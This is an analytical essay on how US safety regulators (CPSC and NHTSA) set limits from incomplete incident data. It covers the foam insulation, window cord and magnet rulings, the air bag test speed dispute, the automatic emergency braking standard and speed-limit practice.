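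The court's own opinion contains the best argument against waiting. The industry had cited 11 studies of a total of about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a statistically significant increase in cancer. Clark conceded that such studies would be very unlikely to detect a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is roughly CPSC's upper figure. At that risk, researchers would expect half an extra case among 10,000 people and only ten among 200,000, which they would have to distinguish from all the cancers that occur anyway. The workers probably breathed more formaldehyde than homeowners did, but the studies had not accounted for how much they breathed or for how long.

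When a risk is this small, a regulator may never get representative data on injuries, but it can often get representative data on exposure. Canada had measured formaldehyde in 651 randomly chosen insulated homes, and CPSC could have run a similar survey that also recorded the age of the foam. The ruling is much easier to defend as a demand for that kind of survey than as a demand for precise estimates of cancer risk.

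### What the legal tests ask

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC must find that a product poses an "unreasonable risk of injury" before regulating it. Courts test this by weighing the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, against the burden the rule places on manufacturers and consumers. CPSC knew how severe the irritation could be but not how likely it was, so the court could not weigh the risk against the burden.

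The act also requires "substantial evidence" for the agency's findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate after considering the evidence against it. This standard is much lower than proof, and judges are not supposed to reweigh the evidence.

Besides substantial evidence, which concerns how well the record supports a finding, the foam industry invoked a separate test of "significant risk," which concerns how large the danger is. Even a perfectly measured risk would fail this second test if it were as small as one in a billion. The industry took the test from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on workplace exposure to benzene, which required the regulator to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It argued that Global 79 could not show this because it gave only an upper limit, and a range of 0 to 51 per million is compatible with no risk. Clark did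 not rule on the argument.

Courts disagree about how strict the substantial evidence test is. The Fifth Circuit thinks Congress wanted courts to scrutinize CPSC more closely than under the usual test, which asks whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A court later applied that usual test to NHTSA's air bag rule. The Tenth and D.C. Circuits see no real difference between the two tests. An agency relying on complaints might therefore do better in those two courts, although the magnet and window cord rules failed there even under the more deferential reading.

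### Window cords and the undisclosed reports

In November 2022 CPSC issued a standard for custom window coverings, the made-to-order blinds and shades that can have long operating cords. Manufacturers would have to remove the cords, make them inaccessible or limit them to 8 inches (20 cm). CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 209 cases between 2009 and 2021 in which a cord strangled or nearly strangled a child aged eight or under, 100 of them fatal. Staff found the cases in newspaper clippings, complaints, death certificates, hospital reports and similar records. The agency called the reports anecdotal and the total a minimum.

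A trade association sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, wrote that CPSC had failed to disclose the individual incident reports behind its estimate of the rule's benefits. The association had obtained about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom of information requests. CPSC produced a spreadsheet summarising the incidents only after the lawsuit began. It said it had withheld the reports to protect the victims' personal and medical information. The court answered that CPSC could have blacked out the sensitive details and released the rest.

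American agencies must publish the critical facts behind a proposed rule while the public can still challenge them. They need not obtain the raw data behind every outside study they cite, but CPSC already had these reports. A challenger must also show that it had something useful to say about the missing material. The association had pointed out a spike in 2009 and 2010, which account for 79 of the 209 incidents, and suggested that one type of shade might be responsible. The industry had since changed its voluntary standard to address that type. The association also complained that the data did not include the age of the products, so nobody could tell whether newer ones were safer.

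Access to the reports might have helped with a more basic problem. The rule covered only custom products, but in 123 of the 209 cases CPSC did not know whether the covering was custom or "stock" (ready-made). Of the other 86 cases, 36 (42%) involved custom products. Depending on the unidentified coverings, the custom share of all 209 cases could be anywhere from 17% to 76%. The association objected to CPSC's assumption that custom products caused over 40% of accidents, since they made up only 20% of coverings in use. The court let the assumption stand, reasoning that agencies sometimes have to guess when they are seriously uncertain.

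The court was more critical of CPSC's cost estimates. CPSC had multiplied the expected percentage increase in manufacturing costs by average prices, but it took those prices from a survey of two large retailers' online catalogues, which consisted almost entirely of stock products. Custom coverings are more expensive on average and can cost up to $5,000 each, so both the low and the high estimate of the rule's cost were probably too low. Pan also found many arithmetic errors, which outsiders can catch only when they can see the figures. In one calculation, 54.4% of 134,867 shipments came to zero.

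The ruling did not require a representative sample of strangulations. The court accepted that accessible cords endanger children and that the industry's voluntary standard still allowed dangerous ones. CPSC could show without an injury rate that removing a blind's operating cord prevents strangulation by that cord. But it needed a rate to estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent, and it had not let outsiders check that calculation.

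### Magnets that nobody could identify

In the magnet case, the sample was representative but still failed. Magnet sets contain a hundred or more small, powerful balls that people arrange into shapes. If a child swallows two or more, they can clamp together inside the body and cut off the blood supply to the tissue between them. In 2014 CPSC required magnets in these sets either to be too large to swallow or to have a flux index (a measure of magnetic strength) of no more than 50. Magnets in the sets typically measured 400 to 500. The limit came from an existing standard for children's toys, so CPSC used the incident data only to estimate whether the benefits justified the costs.

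To estimate how many injuries its magnet set rule would prevent, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) searched a nationwide sample of emergency room reports for relevant words and found 86 injuries. Only nine reports named a brand of magnet set. CPSC classed the other 77 as possibly involving magnet sets because they contained phrases such as "magnetic ball". It scaled up all 86 to get an estimate of about 900 injuries a year. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), Judge Ebel wrote for the Tenth Circuit that the real number could be anywhere between 90 and 900, and the court struck down the rule. Weighting the reports cannot solve this problem, because it multiplies the doubtful cases along with the certain ones.

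Ebel's other objection was that the injury data stopped in June 2012. By July, ten of the 13 leading distributors had agreed to stop selling magnet sets. Sales, which had totaled 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, later fell to fewer than 25,000 a year. Ebel calculated that emergency visits had dropped by only about 100 a year, from an average of 610. Sets that people already owned may partly explain why visits fell less than sales, although CPSC thought a set lasted about a year. The small drop would also make sense if many of the "possible" cases had involved other magnets.

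Judge Bacharach dissented, citing a survey of doctors and a published study that both indicated injuries rose sharply once magnet sets became popular. He also defended CPSC's choice of dates, because data from before the agency intervened were the best guide to an unregulated market. This argument is strong, because if a regulator's threats have already reduced sales, the recent injury rate understates what the rate would be if the regulator gave up on the rule. But CPSC had explained this only briefly, and the majority wanted to know why enforcing the toy standard would not keep injuries down.

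Reason's *Zen Magnets Wins a Very Rare Victory* reports that Zen Magnets, the company that sued, said this was apparently the first time in 33 years that a court had struck down a CPSC rule. The Consumer Federation of America (2016) reported grave concern among consumer groups and paediatricians.

CPSC's second rule, *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), survived a court challenge. It kept the limit of 50 but covered more products, including jewellery. This time CPSC left unidentified magnets out of its main estimate. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), CPSC could clearly link the products to an average of more than 700 medically treated injuries a year between 2017 and 2021. CPSC estimated that these injuries cost society $51.8 million a year and that the rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million.

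The unidentified cases would have added $167.9 million. If they all involved the same products, the main estimate captured less than a quarter of the harm. But the rule looked worthwhile without them, so CPSC no longer had to identify those magnets. A regulator with ambiguous records can often do the same by counting only the cases it is sure of and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

The new data were still far from perfect. Industry groups complained that CPSC had not separated children who swallowed one magnet from those who swallowed several, and only the latter are usually in danger. At the hearing, their lawyer suggested using medical images to tell the two groups apart, according to Morrison Foerster's *Tenth Circuit Hears Challenge to Lower Court's Ruling on High-Powered Magnets*. The court found it enough that children admitted to hospital accounted for $41.7 million of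 the $51.8 million, since few of them were likely to have been admitted because of a single magnet. The judges also credited CPSC for acknowledging the gaps in its data, and noted that it had asked the public for better sales figures and received none. Gelman (2026), in *Magnet Dangers Persist Despite Rules*, still treated the standard as in force in January 2026, but warned that children were still swallowing magnets.

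### The cost of waiting

Almost six years passed between the ruling against the first magnet rule and the start of the second. According to the Tenth Circuit, ingestions had fallen under the first rule and surged after the court struck it down. The injuries that CPSC could firmly attribute to these magnets cost $51.8 million a year, or about $260 million between 2017 and 2021. A rule would not have prevented all of them. The court was also not responsible for the whole delay, because CPSC spent part of that time on recalls, information campaigns and voluntary standards, and its staff did not give the commissioners a new briefing on the hazard until June 2020.

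The delay did produce better evidence. Injuries rose after the ruling, which suggested that most of the unidentified magnets were of the kind the first rule had covered. But this evidence existed only because more children had swallowed magnets, so it would be hard to justify deliberately waiting for it.

Regulators can take some action without a general rule. CPSC carried out 20 recalls of hazardous magnets between 2010 and 2022, covering over 13.8 million units. It also brought a case against Zen Magnets, in which an administrative law judge recalled the magnets the company had sold without adequate warnings (Tenth Circuit, 2020). These measures do not require a national injury estimate, but they address one product at a time, usually after people have bought it, and imitations can replace whatever the agency removes.

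Waiting looks more reasonable for the foam. Even by CPSC's highest estimate, 100,000 people living for nine years in homes insulated with it would develop about five extra cancers, or about two after the rough Canadian correction. A random survey was feasible, might have halved the estimated risk, and would have helped CPSC decide between a ban and an installation standard. The irritation was a stronger reason to act quickly, but a standard for installers might have prevented much of it.

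The window cord case is more difficult because the harm was death and the mechanism was obvious. CPSC staff thought delaying the rule's effective date would reduce its benefits very little, since most of the dangerous coverings would take years to wear out anyway. That is true of the first few years, but each extra year of sales puts more corded blinds in homes, where they typically last seven years or more, so much of the harm from a delay comes later.

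Publishing the incident reports would have taken much less time than collecting a new sample. CPSC already had the 209 reports and could have released redacted versions with its proposal. It is hard to see how that would have hurt children, whereas withholding the reports was one reason the whole rule was struck down. A regulator therefore has little excuse for relying on unpublished records that it could release. Whether it should also wait for a representative sample depends on how long the sample would take, how much harm would occur in the meantime, and whether a better estimate could plausibly change the rule.

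## The view that a provisional limit should be set under uncertainty: the air bag test speed

A regulator sometimes needs records that do not exist yet. Nobody can collect a representative sample of crashes involving an air bag that no car has yet. A regulator who waits for that sample leaves the old rule in force, which is also a decision made without good data. Supporters of provisional limits would rather choose the most defensible number now and review it later.

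This approach can produce the missing evidence, because researchers can study how products built to the new limit perform once manufacturers sell them. An agency that has admitted its doubts can also change the limit without explaining away earlier claims of certainty, and its critics know which assumptions to test. The danger is that the review never happens and the provisional limit becomes permanent.

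In May 2000 NHTSA issued an interim rule that set the test speed for crashing cars carrying unbelted dummies into a barrier at 25 mph (40 km/h) rather than 30 mph (48 km/h). Supporters of each speed said theirs was the cautious choice, and a federal court eventually had to decide whether an agency can justify a rule by its own uncertainty.

### From 30 mph to 25 mph

The dispute goes back to 1993, when NHTSA began requiring air bags in new cars and light trucks. Judge Tatel explains in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2004) that manufacturers had to show that a dummy the size of an average man would avoid serious injury when the vehicle hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, with and without a seat belt. Air bags saved thousands of lives, but they had to inflate almost instantly, and the force could kill someone sitting too close. By February 1997 NHTSA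 had documented 38 crashes in which an air bag killed a child. Air bags had also killed 21 drivers and two adult passengers.

NHTSA responded the next month with a first provisional measure, which let manufacturers replace the unbelted crash test with a sled test. In the sled test, a machine accelerates the vehicle backwards and the air bag fires at a preset moment, without any collision. The test was nominally 30 mph but only about as severe as a 22 mph crash, so manufacturers could quickly switch to less forceful air bags. NHTSA planned to end this option in September 2001, by which time it expected better technology.

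In 1998 Congress kept the sled test in force until NHTSA replaced it. It also told the agency to write a rule that would improve protection for people of different sizes, with and without seat belts, while minimising the danger from air bags. The final deadline was March 2000, so NHTSA could not wait for better data.

The agency revised the test speed more than once. It proposed 30 mph in 1998 and a range of 25 to 30 mph in 1999. A later draft set 25 mph at first and 30 mph in a second stage beginning in September 2007. The final version, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, dropped the second stage. It set 25 mph for vehicles phased in between September 2003 and August 2006, and the agency promised to decide on the long-term speed after collecting data for several years.

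### The count of air bag deaths

The death counts came from NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations, the small programme with hand-picked cases. NHTSA reported that by April 2000 investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers, and were still examining 38 other deaths. The agency estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people over roughly the same period, or about 34 for each confirmed death.

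These cases were good evidence of what caused the deaths. All 92 children were very close to the instrument panel when the air bag fired. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats, and nearly all of the older children were unrestrained, so most had moved forward when the driver braked. Most of the fatal crashes happened at fairly low speeds, and NHTSA thought the victims would probably have escaped death or serious injury if the air bag had not gone off.

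NHTSA divided air bag deaths by the number of registered vehicles to find out whether the danger was falling. In their first 27 months on the road, vehicles from the 1998 model year had 0.48 air bag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for the two previous model years. The rate fell by two-thirds, but gentler air bags were not the only cause. In cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999. The share riding in front therefore also fell by about two-thirds, although over a somewhat different period.

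The count of confirmed air bag deaths probably missed some in severe crashes. An air bag death is easy to recognise in a slow crash because little else could have killed the person, but a severe crash may cause several injuries that could each be fatal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that it had analysed frontal crash deaths among drivers of cars with air bags, and that air bags were the most likely source of the fatal injuries in about 15% of them. If that is right, the confirmed cases understated the harm and were a misleading guide to the speeds at which it happened.

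### Crash samples and laboratory tests

The best statistical argument for 30 mph came from a national sample of crashes between 1993 and 1997. NHTSA found that about half of deaths in frontal crashes occurred when the vehicle's speed changed by less than 30 mph (51% for unbelted people and 47% for belted people). The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, added that almost 20% of the deaths fell between 25 and 30 mph, so lowering the test speed to 25 mph cut the share of deaths within the test's range from about 50% to about 30%. A crash at 30 mph also has 44% more energy than one at 25 mph, because crash energy rises with the square of speed.

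The recorded speed changes were probably too low, since Niehoff and Gabler later found that estimates in the same federal sampling system were 23% too low on average. If the underestimate was as large in fatal frontal crashes, a recorded change of 30 mph meant an actual change of about 39 mph (30/0.77), and even a 30 mph test covered well under half of the deaths.

The speeds at which people die do not show how many of them a stronger air bag would save. The Insurance Institute argued that drivers in these crashes were dying because the front of the vehicle crushed them, they were thrown out, or the air bag itself killed them. It said it knew of no otherwise survivable frontal crash in which the air bag had been too weak. That is useful evidence, but it does not prove much, because it is hard to tell from one wrecked car whether a stronger air bag would have saved the driver.

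NHTSA's own crash tests showed only whether existing cars could already pass at 30 mph. *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (NHTSA, 2000) covers 14 vehicles from model years 1998 and 1999, after manufacturers had redesigned many air bags to be gentler. With unbelted dummies the size of an average man, 12 of the 14 vehicles met every injury limit for the driver and 13 did so for the passenger. Car makers had claimed that returning to 30 mph would force them to make air bags more powerful, but these results suggest that most would not have needed to.

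The results were worse when testers put a dummy the size of a small woman in seven of the vehicles. The driver dummy met every limit in five vehicles and the passenger dummy in four, but only three vehicles passed in both seats. NHTSA had chosen the vehicles to cover a range of types and sizes, not at random. Even with a random sample, three passes out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 82% for the share of models that would pass.

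Seat position also affected the results. NHTSA had placed the small dummy's seat as far forward as it would go, although research at the University of Michigan had found that even drivers of that size generally sit further back. When NHTSA moved the driver's seat back three inches in two models that had failed, the driver dummy passed in both. Consumer groups still wanted the forward position, arguing that some people do sit there and that a test should cover the worst case.

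The 1999 Saturn SL1, a small car, passed the 30 mph test by a margin of at least 20% with both sizes of dummy. It also passed a test in which the air bag fired with the small dummy against the steering wheel. Its driver air bag held about 42 litres, compared with an average of 54 litres for the previous model year. A car could therefore protect both sizes of driver at 30 mph without an especially large air bag. It was much less clear that every manufacturer could do this in every pickup and SUV by 2003, because NHTSA had run only three 30 mph tests and one 25 mph test with the small dummy in light trucks and similar vehicles.

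### Caution in both directions

In February 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (a federal agency that investigates accidents), the Insurance Institute and several other safety organisations wrote to oppose a return to the 30 mph test speed. They feared that some air bags would go back to the power levels that had killed people, without giving unbelted people any more protection in faster crashes.

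NHTSA chose 25 mph for a different reason. It agreed with the consumer groups that a 30 mph test would not require a general increase in air bag power, but it worried about how much manufacturers would have to do at once. They were about to install sensors and other new technology, and their vehicles would have to pass tests with a family of new dummies.

NHTSA gave the example of an air bag with two levels of inflation. To protect a small woman sitting far forward in a 30 mph crash, the air bag has to inflate very early, so engineers might make its weaker first stage faster. But the first stage is also the one that would fire in slower crashes, when it should be as gentle as possible because an unbelted child may have slid up against the dashboard. A 25 mph test makes this conflict easier to manage.

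NHTSA also treated deaths caused by air bags as worse than deaths that air bags fail to prevent. Unlike most safety equipment, which only absorbs energy in a crash, an inflating air bag adds some. In 1997 the agency had called it unacceptable for a safety device to kill significant numbers of people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. It also feared that people would turn against air bags if the new ones proved dangerous. These concerns, which many people would share, are partly value judgements, and no crash sample could have settled how much weight they deserved.

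Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, saw the lower speed as the reckless choice. In *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, its lawyers Tankersley and Vladeck (2003) cited NHTSA's own estimate that a 25 mph test could lead to 0 to 395 additional deaths. By comparison, the crash tests in the new rule would save at most 55 lives.

The number of additional deaths, from 0 to 395, depended mostly on what car makers would choose to do. The baseline was the protection that existing vehicles gave. If manufacturers kept their air bags as they were, there would be no additional deaths. The upper end assumed that they would weaken their air bags until they only just passed at 25 mph, which Tankersley and Vladeck accepted was the worst case. The range doesn't measure statistical error, and NHTSA was not predicting a figure near the middle.

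NHTSA thought manufacturers were unlikely to weaken their air bags much. Its economic analysis found that doing so would save hardly any money. Manufacturers also wanted good results in the government's rating programme, which crashed cars at 35 mph with belted dummies, and they had promised in writing not to reduce protection significantly. The best evidence was how they had behaved since 1997. Although the sled test was only as severe as a 22 mph crash, most of the vehicles NHTSA tested still passed at 30 mph with the average male dummy. The industry pointed out that earlier forecasts of 1,250 deaths from the sled test had not come true.

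That record was encouraging but covered only about two years. Manufacturers also had reason to think, when they redesigned their air bags for the 1998 models, that the 30 mph test would return in 2001, so they might have behaved differently under a permanent rule. An interim rule keeps some of that pressure on them, and NHTSA warned that it would respond if they reduced protection, possibly by raising the test speed.

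Tankersley and Vladeck also argued that NHTSA was contradicting itself. The flexibility it wanted to give manufacturers would matter only if some of them used it to build vehicles that could no longer pass at 30 mph, so the agency could not ignore the deaths that would follow. This is a good objection to treating the risk as zero. But it does not make 395 a likely figure, because a manufacturer could give up a little protection at high speed without going down to the legal minimum.

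NHTSA also projected a worst case for the higher speed, in which a 30 mph test might cause up to 1,345 additional serious but non-fatal injuries. This assumed that manufacturers would use air bags with only one level of inflation, and the extra injuries disappeared when the agency's model included air bags with several levels. Both worst cases therefore depended on manufacturers making poor design choices. The agency could not choose between 25 and 30 mph from a general preference for caution without some estimate of how likely each error was and how much harm it would do.

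One of the two errors would also be harder to detect. If air bags started killing children in slow crashes again, investigators would probably notice quickly, as they had in the 1990s. If weaker air bags let more unbelted adults die in fast crashes, nobody could identify the individual victims, so researchers would have to compare death rates across many crashes, which takes years. This is a reason to worry about the lower speed, because the hand-picked investigations that revealed the first problem would be unlikely to reveal the second.

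### The 2004 judgment

Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety challenged the 25 mph speed in court. In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit ruled for NHTSA on both claims.

Their first claim was that NHTSA had disobeyed Congress by failing to improve protection. Tatel thought this depended on what the new rule had to improve on. If the baseline was the sled test, a 25 mph crash test was clearly an improvement. If the baseline was the protection cars already gave, the rule might require no improvement for an average-sized unbelted man, since most of the tested cars already passed at 30 mph. The court let NHTSA use the sled test as its baseline, largely because Congress had told the agency to keep that test until a new rule changed it.

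This part of the judgment relied on the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in 2024, so a court would now have to decide for itself what "improve" means. NHTSA might still win, because the provision on the sled test supports its reading.

The other claim was that the choice of speed was arbitrary. The court applied the usual lenient test for agency decisions, rather than the closer scrutiny that some courts give to consumer product rules. Even under this test, an agency must describe its evidence and connect it to its decision, and cannot simply say that the facts are uncertain. Tatel found that NHTSA had met this requirement. Over half of the vehicles in its 30 mph tests had failed the limits for small women, the agency had little experience testing light trucks with the small dummy,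 and it had explained why it could not predict how fast the technology would improve.

Public Citizen cited a 1984 case in which the same court ruled against NHTSA for suspending a tyre-testing regulation. There, the agency was unsure whether its evidence of flaws in the tests justified the suspension. In the air bag case, it was unsure how technology would develop but was clear about why that uncertainty favoured 25 mph. An agency can therefore rely more safely on uncertainty about the future than on doubts about its own reasons.

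The rule's interim status also helped NHTSA's case. Public Citizen argued that even if 25 mph made sense at first, the agency had no good reason to drop the later move to 30 mph. Tatel replied that nothing in the law stops an agency from gathering data before it sets standards for the distant future, an approach he called "eminently sensible". He also left predictions about manufacturers' behaviour to the agency.

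The court only had to decide whether NHTSA had given rational reasons for choosing 25 mph, so its ruling does not show that 25 mph was the better speed. Tatel accepted that the evidence might have supported 30 mph too.

### Whether the review would happen

For the review, NHTSA planned to follow real crashes, keep testing new vehicles with unbelted dummies at various speeds, including 30 mph, and publish an annual report on how far manufacturers exceeded the 25 mph requirement. The annual report was particularly important because it would test the prediction that manufacturers would not weaken their air bags. It could also reveal a problem before enough people had died for it to show up in crash statistics.

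In June 2001 NHTSA published a monitoring plan for public comment. That December, its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2001) rejected a compromise from four consumer groups, who wanted a 30 mph test for cars and a 25 mph test for light trucks, vans and SUVs. The groups argued that stiff truck frames were the main obstacle to the higher speed. NHTSA replied that this was only one of its six reasons, that many small cars also stop abruptly in a crash, and that it still could not say how long manufacturers would need to make all the new technology work together.

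By the time of the judgment, the losing side doubted that a proper review was coming. Claybrook and Ditlow (2004), who led the two groups that had just lost, complained in *Court Ruling in Air Bag Case Misguided; Public Remains at Risk* that NHTSA had taken no public steps towards a permanent rule and had not released its data on air bag performance. They thought it was already too late to finish a new rule by 2006. They overstated their case by saying that the lower speed "will result" in 400 deaths a year, which presented the worst case as a forecast. But their complaint about the data is important, because until NHTSA released them, outsiders could not use them to check the prediction on which the interim rule depended.

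The interim rule of 2000 made delay easy. Raising the test speed required a new decision, with public comment and time for manufacturers to adapt, so if NHTSA did nothing, the speed would stay at 25 mph whatever the evidence showed. The 1997 sled option, by contrast, had an expiry date, and the 30 mph test would have returned automatically if neither NHTSA nor Congress had acted. The two-stage draft would have worked in a similar way.

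Tankersley and Vladeck argued that NHTSA could have set 30 mph and collected the same data. It could also have relaxed the rule if manufacturers had trouble complying, as it did in January 2003, when it reduced the first-year requirements because of supplier problems. NHTSA answered that setting a date for 30 mph would have required it to predict when the technology would be ready. That is a fair reason not to promise 30 mph in 2007, but it does not explain why the interim rule lacked a firm deadline for the review. NHTSA could have committed to publishing the test results and deciding by a certain date whether to keep 25 mph, without saying in advance what it would decide.

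## The view that the number should come from tests, practice or feasibility

Incident data can be good enough to show that something is dangerous but not where to set a legal limit. If a file misses half of the deaths, the recorded half still show that people are dying, but a risk curve fitted to them may be badly wrong. Supporters of the fourth view would therefore use incidents to establish the problem and take the number from another source. CPSC did this when it took its magnet limit from a toy standard, as did NHTSA when it based its proposed hood test on an international rule.

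A number set this way has practical advantages. A manufacturer can find out whether a car passes a crash test before selling it, and a critic with a laboratory can repeat the test. Nobody has to estimate how many minor injuries went unreported. The number also stays the same when newspaper coverage causes a surge in complaints.

### Feasibility: automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. In 2021 Congress told the Transportation Department to require these systems on new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards. NHTSA issued Standard 127 in May 2024 and made small changes that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

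The system must apply the brakes at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) when it is about to hit a pedestrian, but it does not have to prevent the crash. The requirement is stricter on a test track, where the car must avoid touching the target at speeds of up to 100 km/h (62 mph).

NHTSA used crash records to establish the size of the problem. In the May rule, attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), it counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. That year 6,272 pedestrians also died, 65% of them struck by the front of a light vehicle. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

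The records also influenced what the tests had to cover. Since 77% of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, NHTSA included tests in darkness. Twenty manufacturers had voluntarily promised in 2016 to fit low-speed braking systems, but the great majority of deaths and injuries happened above 40 km/h, beyond the speeds the promise covered.

None of this is a reason to choose 100 km/h in particular. About 40% of fatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with limits above 60 mph, and a posted limit is a poor guide to how quickly one car was closing on another. NHTSA defended the speeds it had chosen mainly by citing what cars could already do. One vehicle from the 2023 model year avoided hitting the vehicle ahead at every test speed and in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest test. It cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it to meet the rule.

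The Alliance thought this was thin evidence for a requirement on every new car. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had tested six vehicles at up to 70 km/h, and only three had avoided the target every time. The Alliance also pointed out that the moment the brakes came on had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in tests of three vehicles. Those tests were at 16 to 40 km/h, but if the variation were as large at 100 km/h, the car would travel another four metres before braking.

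The industry asked NHTSA to lower the top speeds, to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The last request shows that a threshold depends on the pass rule as well as the test speed. Suppose a car avoids the target in 95% of runs and faces 20 different tests. If it gets one run at each test and must succeed every time, it has a 36% chance of passing them all. If it needs only five successes in seven runs of each test, at the same speeds, its chance is about 93%.

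NHTSA refused all three requests. It argued that the law allows it to force manufacturers to develop better technology, so a standard can be practicable even if no existing car passes every test. It also pointed to rapid progress. In the Insurance Institute's 70 km/h tests with a stationary car, the share of vehicles that avoided hitting the car in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. This is good evidence that systems were improving, but it doesn't show how soon the slowest manufacturers would manage 100 km/h.

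The Alliance challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

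The agency's main evidence again came from vehicle tests. Preliminary results for 2025 models suggested that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA did not announce lower test speeds, but it asked for data on whether the standard is practicable, so the speeds could still change.

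A threshold based on feasibility can therefore change while the number of deaths stays the same. It also gives manufacturers some control over the evidence, because they decide how much to spend on better sensors. A regulator that relaxes its rules whenever progress is slow rewards companies for being slow. NHTSA can reduce this problem by considering the best affordable car rather than the average one, as it did in 2024.

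### Practice: the speeds that drivers choose

American traffic engineers have often based speed limits on how fast people already drive. They measure the speeds of free-flowing traffic, find the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit close to it. Engineers were using this 85th-percentile rule by the 1940s because they assumed that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road. Drivers' speeds are usually similar, so a limit well below the 85th percentile puts many ordinary drivers in violation, while a limit above it brings only a few more into compliance. The method needs no crash data, and anyone with a radar gun can check the result.

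Crash research later seemed to support the rule. In 1964, David Solomon of the federal Bureau of Public Roads published *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, which compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed with those of about 290,000 drivers on the same rural highways. The crash involvement rate followed a U-shaped curve. It was lowest near the average speed or slightly above it, and much higher for very slow and very fast drivers. Julie Cirillo found a similar pattern on interstate highways in 1968. The 85th percentile is usually about one standard deviation above the average, so it lay fairly close to the bottom of the curve.

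Solomon could measure the speeds of passing traffic, but for the crashes he had to use estimates from accident reports. Errors in those estimates can produce a U-shaped curve even if speed makes no difference to the risk of crashing. Suppose that traffic speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mph, that drivers who crash have exactly the same speeds as everyone else, and that the estimated crash speeds contain random errors with a standard deviation of 6 mph. The recorded crash speeds will then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 mph. At a distance of *d* mph from the average speed, the apparent rate of involvement, compared with the true one, is

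(6 / 8.5) × e^(*d*²/144).

This is 0.71 at the average speed and 1.9 at 12 mph above or below it. Drivers 12 mph from the average would seem 2.7 times as likely to crash as drivers at the average, purely because of mistakes in the reports. The calculation shows why Solomon's curve is weak evidence for a particular speed limit, but not that the whole curve was an artefact, because real errors may have been smaller or less random.

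Another problem with the slow side of the curve was that some of the slow vehicles in crash reports were slowing down to turn, and the turn may have mattered more than their speed. When researchers in Indiana left out turning vehicles a few years later, slow drivers looked considerably less dangerous.

In its 2017 study *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles*, the National Transportation Safety Board found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed has the lowest crash rate on all types of road. It also warned that raising a limit can lead people to drive faster, which raises the 85th percentile and seems to justify another increase. The Board recommended that the federal handbook stop advising engineers to set limits within 5 mph of the 85th percentile.

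The current edition of that handbook, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2023), keeps the 85th percentile as one factor, along with land use, road design, walking and cycling, and past crashes. On urban and suburban main roads, it advises engineers not to rely on the 85th percentile alone.

This change seems right, because practice reflects the preferences of the drivers whose speeds engineers measure. Drivers have reasons to avoid crashing, but they bear little of the risk to a person crossing the street. On a shopping street where the 85th percentile speed is 40 mph, a 40 mph limit might suit most drivers, but on the German risk curve about a quarter of pedestrians hit at that speed die, compared with 7% at 30 mph.

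### Modelling several candidates: speed limiters for trucks

A regulator can estimate what would happen at several thresholds instead of defending a single one. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, did this in 2016 when they proposed electronic speed limiters for trucks and buses weighing more than 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). They left the maximum speed blank and analysed limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph. The highest figure came from the industry's main trade group, the American Trucking Associations, which had asked in 2006 for a cap of 68 mph on new trucks. A road safety group and nine trucking companies had made a similar request.

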